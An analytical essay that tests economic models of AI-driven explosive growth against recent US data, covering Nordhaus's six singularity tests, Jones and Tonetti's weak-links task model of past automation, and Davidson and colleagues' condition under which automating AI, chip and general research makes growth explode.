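| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | Down 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Fails |
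| Capital grows relative to output, ever faster | Ratio down 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same three periods | Fails |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Passes |
| Wage growth rises | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Fails |

(The information capital figures add together information-processing equipment and intellectual property such as software and R&D.)

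Some of the tests fail by a wide margin. If effective capital per worker grew 15 per cent a year, the ratio of effective capital to output would initially rise by about 9 per cent a year and wages by about 4.6 per cent. But a 10 per cent rate of improvement is plausible for computers, while most of the US capital stock consists of buildings and ordinary equipment. The comparison is therefore evidence against the view that capital as a whole is improving as fast as computers, which few people held.

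Nordhaus extrapolates the two trends that passed, an exercise he calls primitive. Capital's share of income, rising at 0.47 points a year, would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Assuming instead that the ratio of capital's share to labour's grows at a constant rate, which may suit an accelerating model better than a straight line, moves the date by only a few years. The shortage of data is a bigger problem, because the steep part of the trend began around 2000 and Nordhaus's series ended in 2013.

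A mismatch between the model and the test matters more. In the model, K is information capital and L is every other input, but Nordhaus extrapolates the income of all capital, including houses and offices. Suppose information capital, which wears out fast, costs 30 per cent of its value a year to use, and other capital costs 10 per cent. Information capital, which is a tenth of the capital stock, would then earn about a quarter of capital's income, or roughly a tenth of national income. Starting from a tenth, the model's capital share would take about 120 years to reach 80 per cent under the simulation's assumptions, twice as long as starting from 38 per cent.

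Nordhaus projects the trend since 1960 in information capital's share of the capital stock and finds that the share stays below 80 per cent for at least a century. On the figures in the table, it would reach 80 per cent around 2150. At the slower pace of 1990 to 2012, that would take more than four centuries. Computers and related equipment shrank from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of the capital stock after 1990 because their prices fell faster than their quantity rose.

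### Shares of money and errors in prices

Nordhaus anticipated the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. Overstating inflation in this way would lower measured growth in both wages and TFP. Some of this error cancels in the tests of capital prices and the capital-output ratio, because they use the price of capital goods relative to that of output, which includes machines and software.

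Nordhaus considers the two tests that passed largely immune to errors in price indexes. Capital's share is capital income divided by total income, both in current dollars, so calculating it requires no price index. If statisticians misjudge how much software has improved this year, firms still pay the same amounts to workers and shareholders. Information capital's share is slightly more vulnerable, because statisticians use price indexes to convert the cost of old equipment into current prices. Both shares also depend on what statisticians count as capital.

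Nordhaus estimates how much errors in prices could distort measured growth. Businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology in 2002. If statisticians understate the quality of what businesses buy, the missing progress is counted as higher TFP in the industries that use it, so he considers only consumer purchases, worth about 2.5 per cent of GDP. He calculates that if official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate aggregate growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, and the 2017 revision repeats the error. That is about a fifth of average post-war TFP growth, which is not negligible, but a constant error of that size couldn't hide an acceleration.

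The 2017 revision drops the tests of capital prices and wages. One replacement checks whether progress in computing that the statistics miss shows up in the industries that use computers. If airlines' computers were far better than the statistics show, for example, airline TFP should be surging. Between 1987 and 2014, only computer and electronics manufacturing stood out, with TFP growth of 8 per cent a year, and Nordhaus finds no broad acceleration elsewhere.

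The other new test is whether σ exceeds one, and he calls the result ambiguous. Published estimates range from 0.7 for US manufacturing to about 1.25 in an international study. His own estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if he assumes that technology has favoured neither input, and 0.66 if he assumes that it has steadily favoured one. Both estimates fit the same data. If capital's share rises as capital accumulates, it could be because firms can easily replace workers with capital or because technology has shifted towards capital for another reason, and income shares alone are not enough to tell which.

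Nordhaus calculates elasticities above one for information capital over 1929 to 2015, although the figure for information-processing equipment since 2000 is 0.71. These calculations compare each asset's price and share with those of all capital, so they show that firms bought software instead of other assets but don't establish that software replaces workers.

### The record-low labour share and other recent data

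Labour received 53.0 per cent of output in the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by the news agency ANI (2026). The other 47.0 per cent is capital's share as Nordhaus defines it. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 per cent around 2097. The comparison is loose because Nordhaus's projection used the whole economy, but the record low hardly changes his projected date.

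The test passes more clearly than it did in 2015, but AI need not be the cause. Capital's share had already been rising for two decades when the current generation of AI systems arrived. Nordhaus also counts all income other than labour compensation as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties, interest and part of what the self-employed earn from their own work. A firm therefore lowers labour's share, without any new technology, when it raises prices but not wages or replaces its equipment more often.

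Nordhaus's model gives a further reason for doubt. If σ is 1.25, effective capital would have to grow about 10 percentage points a year faster than labour to raise capital's share by 0.47 points. Capital input grew 1.6 points faster than labour input in the Bureau's figures for 2025. Either official statistics leave out most of the improvement in capital, or something else is lowering labour's share.

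The wage data support the same conclusion. In Nordhaus's model, wage growth accelerates while labour's share of income falls, because each worker has ever more capital to work with. Real hourly compensation rose only 1.0 per cent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent. The 2026 figure adjusts pay for consumer prices and Nordhaus's wage series uses output prices, so differences of a few tenths of a point between them mean little. Still, a shrinking labour share with slow wage growth looks more like weak bargaining power or higher profit margins than like his simulation.

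The productivity test has become less clearly negative. Labour productivity has grown 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle, though TFP growth was only 0.8 per cent in 2025. Nordhaus warned that faster productivity growth could have many causes. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let them go, which raises output per hour without better technology.

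The capital-output ratio barely moved in 2025, when capital input grew 2.7 per cent and output 2.6 per cent. This measure of capital weights assets by rental cost, whereas Nordhaus used the value of the stock, but neither measure shows the rapid rise that his model implies. His figures for capital-goods prices and information capital's share end in 2012, before the recent surge of spending on data centres, so they can't show whether that spending has changed either trend.

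### Hanson and the Effective Altruism Forum

The economist Robin Hanson largely accepted the results. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he counts four of the six predictions as rejected, adds that the best estimates put σ below one, and asks whether anyone can find a simple singularity model that fits the data better. His point about σ is more damaging, because the model doesn't accelerate at all when σ is below one, but he is more confident in it than Nordhaus's estimates justify. Estimates from past decades also reflect how well past machines replaced workers. An AI system that could do a whole job, including the parts that earlier software left to people, could raise σ.

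Commenters in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* discuss how much the tests should change anyone's forecast. One considers them real evidence against a singularity soon and, based on economic arguments of this kind, would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 per cent, while still giving an early one a meaningful probability. Another suspects that Nordhaus himself would say less than 10 per cent. Neither estimate can be derived from the tests alone, because the tests extrapolate trends within one model, and a probability would also require a judgement about how likely that model is to be right.

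The thread also compares Nordhaus with David Roodman, whose projection extends the long-run trend of a single quantity and allows for random shocks. One commenter objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of short-term data and makes much stronger assumptions about technological change. The commenter also thinks Roodman's projection is too early, perhaps by 20 to 40 years, because his model leaves out the tendency of slow growth to persist. Both criticisms seem fair. Nordhaus's model at least yields several predictions that one can check separately, unlike a curve fitted to one series.

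### Automated research and the six tests

Nordhaus knew of models in which research feeds back into growth, but he set them aside because productivity growth had not accelerated and because the models assumed no diminishing returns to research. The second reason does not apply to the semi-endogenous models, in which growth can explode even though ideas get harder to find.

An explosion also doesn't require σ above one. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, the elasticity is below one and growth still explodes once machines do every research task. An economy could therefore fail Nordhaus's substitution test every year until shortly before a takeoff. Such a model would meet Hanson's request for one that fits the data better, but the fit is weak evidence for it, because it predicts little unusual until automation is nearly complete.

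Even complete automation of research might barely raise capital's share of income at first. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the United States spends about one twentieth of its labour bill on R&D workers. With labour's share at 53 per cent, that is 2.7 per cent of output. If machines did all of this work and earned all of this income, capital's share would rise by less than 3 percentage points, about as much as it rises in six years on Nordhaus's trend. Nordhaus expected the fall in labour's share to give plenty of warning. That is reasonable if workers are replaced gradually across the economy, but a takeoff that began in research could be well under way before anyone could use his tests to distinguish it from existing trends.

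Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* builds on the six indicators in Nordhaus's published paper, which match the 2017 list. It tracks a wider set of indicators so that the result doesn't depend on any single series, and it uses fixed rules to rate how strongly each one points to a takeoff. The lab cautions that positive readings would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove that it is coming. The lab expects capital's share of costs to rise in research as well as in production, and a measure limited to research could detect a change that is not visible in the national figure.

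The lab also expects interest rates to rise greatly. Nordhaus's equations imply that they would rise, because once output is proportional to AK, each unit of capital earns a return proportional to A, which keeps growing. He writes, however, that interest rates would fall to zero.

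## Jones and Tonetti's accounts of past automation

In Nordhaus's model, growth takes off only if capital replaces labour easily. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the tasks in production are poor substitutes for one another, but growth in their model can still explode. They use the model to trace the sources of US TFP growth since 1950 and then to project future growth. They call their 29 March 2026 version preliminary, and several of the main numbers have changed between versions.

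### Weak links

Production in the model requires a fixed set of tasks. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is only 0.3, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Jones and Tonetti therefore call the tasks weak links.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, while the output of every other task stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

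(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti count half of labour's income, or a third of GDP, as pay for cognitive work.

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The calculation leaves out what happens to the workers the machines replace. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, labour on those tasks would double. At σ = 0.3, the gain from infinite cognitive work would then be about 48 per cent instead of 19.

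The evidence for a σ of 0.3 comes from studies of substitution between capital and labour. Gechert and colleagues find a mean of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, while Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ because, when firms shift tasks from workers to machines, capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks themselves are. A limit of 0.7 would allow σ to be well above 0.3, and Nordhaus's estimate of 1.08 would hardly restrict it.

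Jones and Tonetti also examine computers' share of income in US private business. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though firms have vastly more computing power. If σ were above one, cheaper computing should have raised the share, because firms would have bought enough extra computing to more than offset the lower price. The fall supports a σ below one but doesn't show how far below. The share also rises whenever computers take over new tasks, which may be what happened in the 1990s. The data were published in December 2024, before most of the recent spending on data centres.

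### Capital-augmenting and labour-augmenting productivity

The task model behaves like an ordinary production function with two technology terms, Y = F(A_K K, A_L L). A rise in A_K has the same effect as extra capital, and a rise in A_L the same effect as extra labour. Weighted by income shares, they add up to TFP growth:

TFP growth = s × growth of A_K + (1 − s) × growth of A_L

In US private business between 1950 and 2023, capital's share s averaged 0.35 and TFP grew 1.2 per cent a year. Allowing for rounding, the split is

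1.2 = 0.35 × (−1.0) + 0.65 × 2.3

When income shares are stable, A_L grows about as fast as output per unit of labour, and A_K grows about as fast as output per unit of capital, whatever the value of σ. The −1.0 for A_K is mostly due to measured capital input growing about 0.9 percentage points a year faster than output.

Capital-augmenting productivity, A_K, fell during a period in which machines plainly got better. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to automation, which spreads capital over more tasks. Each task gets less capital, which lowers A_K when σ is below one. Meanwhile, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises labor-augmenting productivity, A_L.

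### Why switching adds nothing at first

A hypothetical firm pays workers $100 a day to sort parcels. A machine could do the job for $110, so the firm keeps the workers. The machine's cost falls 5 per cent a year, and after about two years it reaches $100 and the firm switches. Sorting costs $100 both just before and just after the switch, so inputs of the same value produce the same output and TFP doesn't change. A year later the machine does the job for $95, and TFP rises by 5 per cent times sorting's share of the firm's costs.

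The general proof has the same steps. Firms hand a task to machines when the two costs are equal. The effect of automation on TFP is proportional to the difference between the cost of the newly automated tasks when people do them and their cost when machines do them. At the moment of switching that difference is zero, so the effect is zero too. TFP growth then has only three sources:

TFP growth = z + s × m + (1 − s) × p

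Here m is the average growth of machines' productivity at the tasks they already do, p is the same for people, and z covers everything else, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources. Rearranging gives

TFP growth = (z + p) + s × (m − p)

The second term is the boost from having some of the work done by machines, which improve faster than people.

The proof requires costs to change smoothly and firms to switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper than a worker. If a new AI system suddenly cut the cost of a task from well above a worker's wage to well below it, TFP would jump when firms adopted the system. TFP would also jump if firms took years to adopt a machine that was already cheaper. Both seem likely with AI, so the zero effect on TFP describes an economy without adjustment costs better than it describes the data statisticians should expect to see.

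### Inferring how fast machines improve

Official data give TFP growth and s, but not z + p or m − p. To separate them, Jones and Tonetti use the growth of A_L, which rises when people improve and also when people concentrate on fewer tasks. Write x for the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the newly automated tasks use as much labour as the average human task, concentration adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of A_L. With x at 1.7 per cent and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 points, so

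z + p = 2.3 − 2.4 = −0.1

m − p = (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or about 3.6

Nearly all TFP growth then comes from machines that improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The published 3.6 comes from unrounded figures.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the newly automated tasks use at least the average amount of labour, which makes −0.1 an upper limit and 3.6 a lower limit. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Tasks that are hard for people take a lot of labour, so they should be automated first. This is plausible for arithmetic and welding. But if the newly automated tasks used only half the average labour, the results would be the same as if x were halved.

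No statistical agency publishes x, so Jones and Tonetti got it from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in different years. The unweighted averages of these estimates for private business give an automated share f of 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. These figures imply automation rates of about 1.6, 1.9 and 1.7 per cent a year in the three periods, so automation had not sped up by 2023.

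In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error. That won't solve every problem, because a task has no natural size. A list that divides assembly into twenty tasks and management into three gives a higher f than one that does the reverse. The lists also exclude work that did not exist in 1950. The model treats such work as a new way of doing an old task, but if much of it consists of new tasks that people perform, f has risen more slowly than ChatGPT estimated.

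### Freezing automation in 1950

Suppose machines had kept improving at their historical rate but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. This would leave m, p and z unchanged, so it could reduce TFP growth only by reducing capital's share of income, s.

With the set of automated tasks fixed and σ below one, capital's share falls as machines improve, just as in Nordhaus's model. At σ = 0.3, the ratio of capital's share to labour's falls 2.33 times as fast as effective capital per effective worker grows. The 3.6-point gap between machines and people is enough to shrink the ratio by 8.4 per cent a year, which halves it about every eight years, and growth in capital per worker shrinks it faster still. In reality machines kept taking over tasks, which pushed s back up, and it reached 42 per cent in 2023. Under the freeze, Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that it would have averaged about 6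 per cent and ended near zero. The boost from machines would have averaged 0.06 × 3.6, or 0.2 points a year, instead of nearly 1.3. The loss of just over one point is 87 per cent of TFP growth. (The appendix that should derive the counterfactual share is still blank in the March version, but this rough calculation gives a decline of the right size.)

The 87 per cent is an accounting result, and Jones and Tonetti accept that research effort would probably have shifted if firms could not automate new tasks. The figure also depends on the year in which automation is frozen, because the loss accumulates as capital's share shrinks.

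| Sector | Start of freeze | TFP growth (% a year) | m − p, at least | Share of TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |

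*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The estimates of zero, half and 87 per cent can all be right, because they differ in how much of the later improvement in machines is counted as automation.

Decades of automation did not raise TFP growth, as sceptics point out. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth would have nearly stopped without automation, so steady growth is not evidence that automation was unimportant.

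### Sensitivity to σ and to ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation for private business with other values of σ, and with half the automation rate that ChatGPT reported.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, x halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z + p, at most | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| m − p, at least | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of TFP growth lost, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

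A loss above 100 per cent means that TFP would have fallen. A higher σ makes automation look more important because concentrating workers on fewer tasks then explains more of the growth in A_L, leaving less to be explained by people's own improvement.

The main conclusion holds if σ changes, but not if the automation rate x is halved. The freeze can reduce TFP growth by at most s × (m − p), so with m − p at 0.1 the minimum loss falls to about 0.04 points a year, or 3 per cent of TFP growth. For publishing and software, the lower limit on m − p becomes negative. The automation rate would be half as high if machines did 64 per cent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81, with the 1950 figure unchanged, and an error of that size would not be absurd. The claim that automation produced most of US TFP growth therefore depends on whether ChatGPT can reliably distinguish 64 per cent from 81.

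### Running the model forward

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3, in line with the estimates of Bloom and colleagues. A fixed share of output goes into research. New ideas improve machines, better machines allow more tasks to be automated, and the extra output funds more research.

Both simulations start in 2020. In the first, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. The 9.5-point figure depends heavily on how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality.

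| | Past patterns | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person, 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 2030 | About 2.1% (interpolated) | 6.1% |
| 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income relative to a 2% trend, 2040 | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| 2060 | 1.13 times | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti write that growth on the first path reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Their income figures imply a slightly faster path, because for income to be 13 per cent above trend in 2060, growth must reach about 2.5 per cent around then. On the second path, output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The numbers are still changing, and Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give 13 per cent growth in 2040 for the computer case instead of 9.6.

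Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes on both paths. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. If automation follows past patterns, these two outcomes look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from data available this century which one the economy is heading for.

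There is also a middle case, in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth then depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. This has the same form as the formula that Trammell and Korinek derive, with Φ in place of λ/β. Jones and Tonetti show that, approximately,

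Φ = (p + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

For past patterns, Φ is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or just under one. Jones and Tonetti's more exact figure is 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19 per cent a year, though the economy takes well over a century to get close to that rate. For the computer industry, x is about 4 per cent and Φ is about 2.

The parameter β doesn't appear in the formula because Jones and Tonetti choose the effect of ideas on machines to match the observed rate of improvement. If ideas are harder to find, each idea must improve machines more. Disputes about the size of β therefore matter much less here than in simpler models. The result does depend heavily on x and p. If x were a tenth higher, for example, Φ would exceed one on the first path as well.

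The value of p is close to a guess. The accounting gives only the sum z + p, which is −0.1 at most. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 for p "via introspection", which makes z equal to −0.6. They let z fade to zero in the simulations, so some of the simulated acceleration comes from removing an unexplained drag on productivity. If people did not improve, p would be zero, Φ about 0.81, and eventual growth a little over 4 per cent a year rather than 19. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer writes essays or inverts matrices much better today than in 1950, which suggests that p may well be near zero.

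Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that data ending between 2017 and 2023 cannot show a break caused by AI. The post forecasts that general-purpose robots will match human workers by around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. It also points out that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This is also true in Jones and Tonetti's model, so they disagree about how soon machines will take over work such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class, which Jones and Tonetti say people may keep doing for decades. The post's evidence is mostly rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, which it extends to physical work without much support. But a model calibrated to seventy years of steady automation can't rule out a break either, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue that automation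 can overcome bottlenecks if it advances fast enough.

### The first ten years

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's work, predicts that changes in total growth will look relatively modest even for a couple of decades. This is true of the path that continues past patterns, where income is less than 1 per cent above trend after ten years, but not of the computer path, where income is about 13 per cent above trend after five years and 40 per cent after ten.

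The two paths also differ in TFP growth from the first year. With capital's share at about 0.37 and z + p at −0.1, the decomposition gives TFP growth of 0.37 × 3.6 − 0.1, or 1.2 per cent a year, if past patterns continue, and 0.37 × 9.5 − 0.1, or 3.4 per cent, in the computer case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put TFP growth at about 1.6 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025. Errors of a few tenths of a point could not explain the difference between these figures and 3.4 per cent, so the US economy has not been on the computer path since 2020.

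This result is weaker than it may seem, because the model does not require the break to come in 2020. Jones and Tonetti chose that year as the start of the simulation, and the data could not rule out the same path starting in 2027. A sudden break is also the easiest kind to detect. If m − p instead rose evenly from 3.6 to 9.5 points over ten years, TFP growth would increase by only about 0.2 points each year. After three years it would be up by 0.6 points, less than the fall in TFP growth between 2024 and 2025. Economists would probably need at least five years of data to recognise the change.

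The path that continues past patterns is much harder to test, because growth on it rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. That is as hard to detect as the slowdown that Jones's formula implies without AI.

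## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's explosion condition

Jones and Tonetti treat research as a single activity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues divide it into research on AI software, research on computer chips and general research for the rest of the economy. The split matters because research on chips has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than research elsewhere. Final output is a fourth sector, and AI can take over work in all four. Whether growth explodes depends on how much of the work AI does in each sector, how quickly each kind of research runs into diminishing returns, and labour's share of income.

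### Four sectors and two feedback loops

Call the amount of work that AI systems can do AI labour. It is the product of the money invested in chips, the computing power each dollar buys (H) and the efficiency of the software (S). If spending on chips keeps pace with output Y, the growth rates add:

growth of AI labour = growth of S + growth of H + growth of Y

In the technological feedback loop, AI labour does research on software and chips, and the results increase AI labour without extra spending. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, either by producing goods or by improving general technology A, and the higher output pays for more chips.

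The condition follows from tracing one round of both loops. Let a be the growth rate of AI labour. If AI does a share f of a sector's labour tasks, and the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is one, then AI adds f × a to the growth of that sector's labour input. With λ at one, steady growth in a research sector equals the growth of its research input divided by β. AI therefore adds f_S × a/β_S to the growth of software efficiency and f_H × a/β_H to the growth of chip quality. In final production it adds f_Y × a to output growth, once ordinary capital has caught up. General research adds f_A × a/β_A to TFP growth, and because capital grows along with output, this eventually raises output growth by 1/(1 − α) times as much, where α is capital's share of income. Adding the four effects gives

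a = a × [f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A)] + growth due to human labour

If the sum in brackets is below one, the equation has a solution and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above one, each round of the loops produces more growth in AI labour than went into it, and no steady rate is possible. The explosion condition is therefore

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

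With labour's share, 1 − α, at 0.65, the terms have these weights:

| Sector | Automated share | β | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | f_Y | None | 1.0 |
| AI software | f_S | 1 | 1.0 |
| Chip quality | f_H | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| General technology | f_A | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The automated share counts only work that people did until AI took it over. Older machines are part of ordinary capital. ChatGPT estimated for Jones and Tonetti that machines did 81 per cent of tasks in 2023, but that figure includes older machines, so it doesn't show that the economy has passed any threshold here.

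Automating all general research alone gives a sum of 0.5, so growth would not explode. Automating all final production brings the sum to exactly one, and automating any research as well pushes it above one, so growth would explode. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from their survey of growth models that fully automating production dramatically raises growth, but automating research alone may not.

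### Thresholds and their sensitivity

The weights add up to 7.5, so if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth explodes once that share passes 1/7.5, or 13 per cent. The threshold is 1/6, or 17 per cent, if AI works only in software and chip research, and 20 per cent if it works only in chip research. The last two thresholds don't require AI to have any effect on output, because the technological loop is strong enough by itself.

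| | Equal share in all sectors | Software and chip research | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| β_A at 2.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| β_S at 0.5 | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| β_S at 2 | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| β_H at 0.33 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| β_H at 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| β_H at 1 | 29% | 50% | 100% |

The estimate of 3.1 for β_A comes from aggregate TFP. If the data understate TFP growth by half a point a year, the true value is about 2.2, which lowers the threshold from 13.3 to 13.0 per cent. Even if general research never produced another useful idea, the threshold would rise only to 14.3 per cent. Using labour's record low share of 53 per cent in 2026 would lower it by only about a fifth of a point. Aggregate productivity data are therefore almost irrelevant to this condition, whereas doubling β_H raises the threshold by half.

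Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for economists, that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the impact of automating one in final production. With the values above, it has five times the impact of automating a task in final production and ten times the impact of automating one in general research.

They also calculate how much automation would double long-run growth without making it explosive, and get 8 per cent of tasks. In the simplified equations here, automating a share f of tasks everywhere multiplies the steady growth rate of output by (1 − f)/(1 − 7.5f), so growth doubles at about 7 per cent. The multiplier is 1.5 with 5 per cent of tasks automated, 3.6 with 10 per cent, and nearly 9 with 12 per cent. Near the threshold, a small error in the measured share would therefore change the growth forecast a lot.

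### How good are the estimates for chips and software?

Much of the evidence on software and chips is expressed as r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When λ is one, r is roughly 1/β. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) collect the estimates in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they describe as a rough research note.

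In software, r is about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image classifiers, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for a class of problem-solving programs. The corresponding values of β run from 0.3 to 1.25. These figures measure only reductions in the computing a program needs to do the same job. Including progress on jobs that earlier programs couldn't do at all would raise r. But AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it would lower r. After allowing for that shortage, the note gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for r, which implies the same range for β_S.

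For chips, r has recently been about 5, which corresponds to a β_H of 0.2. Epoch AI uses an r of 5.2 in its own model, calculated by dividing growth in graphics processors' computing power per dollar between 2006 and 2022 by growth in cumulative research spending. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β_H for transistors per chip is also 0.2. This agreement is less reassuring because the calculation for graphics processors takes its research spending data from Bloom and colleagues.

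There are other reasons to doubt that 0.2 will hold. Laboratory equipment and materials account for part of chip research. If human thinking is 60 per cent of the input, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill calculate that r for that part falls to about 3, and β_H becomes 0.33. They then double r to about 6, because better chips also let developers train more capable models, and reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have gone. They lower it slightly further because experts think the current technology is approaching physical limits, which leaves r "comfortably above 1".

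The value of r is probably above one, but calculating the threshold requires a more precise estimate. If r is 4, the threshold rises from 13 per cent to 15 per cent, and if r is 1.5, it rises to 25 per cent. The adjustment for more capable models is the least certain, because nobody has measured how much a better-trained model speeds up chip research.

Allowing for these uncertainties, the note puts the chance that automated research would make AI progress accelerate at about 50 per cent if only software improves, about 75 per cent if chip designs also improve, and about 90 per cent if robots also build the factories. These judgements leave out human obstacles such as regulation, and they concern AI capabilities rather than GDP.

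Another problem with every β in the condition is that researchers estimate returns from periods when research input grew fairly steadily, then apply them to an economy in which research input suddenly surges. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research off the balanced growth path as future work.

### How close is the economy to the threshold?

Davidson and colleagues write that the labour share, the returns to research and the automated share are observable. No statistical agency publishes the automated share, but the model's own assumption implies a rough limit on that share in final production.

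The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Together these trends would multiply AI labour by about ten each year. If σ is one, AI doing 1 per cent of the labour tasks in final production would then add about 1.5 percentage points a year to output growth, before ordinary capital grew in response. A share of 2 per cent would add 3 points, more than the 2.6 per cent growth of US private nonfarm business output in 2025.

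So either f_Y is at most about 1 per cent, or useful AI labour grows much more slowly than computing power and software efficiency suggest, or σ is below one. Ordinary output data rule out a version of the model in which AI already does several per cent of the economy's work and growth follows the simple equations. They do not constrain f_S or f_H, because software and chip research are too small a part of the economy for their automation to show up directly in national output.

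### A simulated shock and what TFP would show

Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. In this case, the sum in the condition is 1 + 0.05 × 6.5, or about 1.32. Fully automating software research alone brings the sum to exactly one, which is not quite enough for an explosion. The result is therefore sensitive to β_S, even though the 13 per cent threshold is not. If β_S is above about 1.5, which is well within the plausible range, the same shock doesn't produce an explosion.

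The equations also make it possible to reconstruct roughly what growth accounting would show after such a shock. Suppose software efficiency initially triples every year, chips improve by 27.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1.3 per cent, while output grows 3 per cent. Suppose also that capital and spending on chips keep up with output, that λ is one, and that the shock causes no immediate jump in research input. (These are separate calculations from Davidson and colleagues' own simulation, and the growth rates are continuous annual rates.)

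| Time | Output growth | TFP growth if AI labour counts as an input | TFP growth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Just after | 10% | 1.3% | 6% |
| One year later | 13% | 1.4% | 8% |
| Two years later | 18% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Three years later | 28% | 1.9% | 17% |

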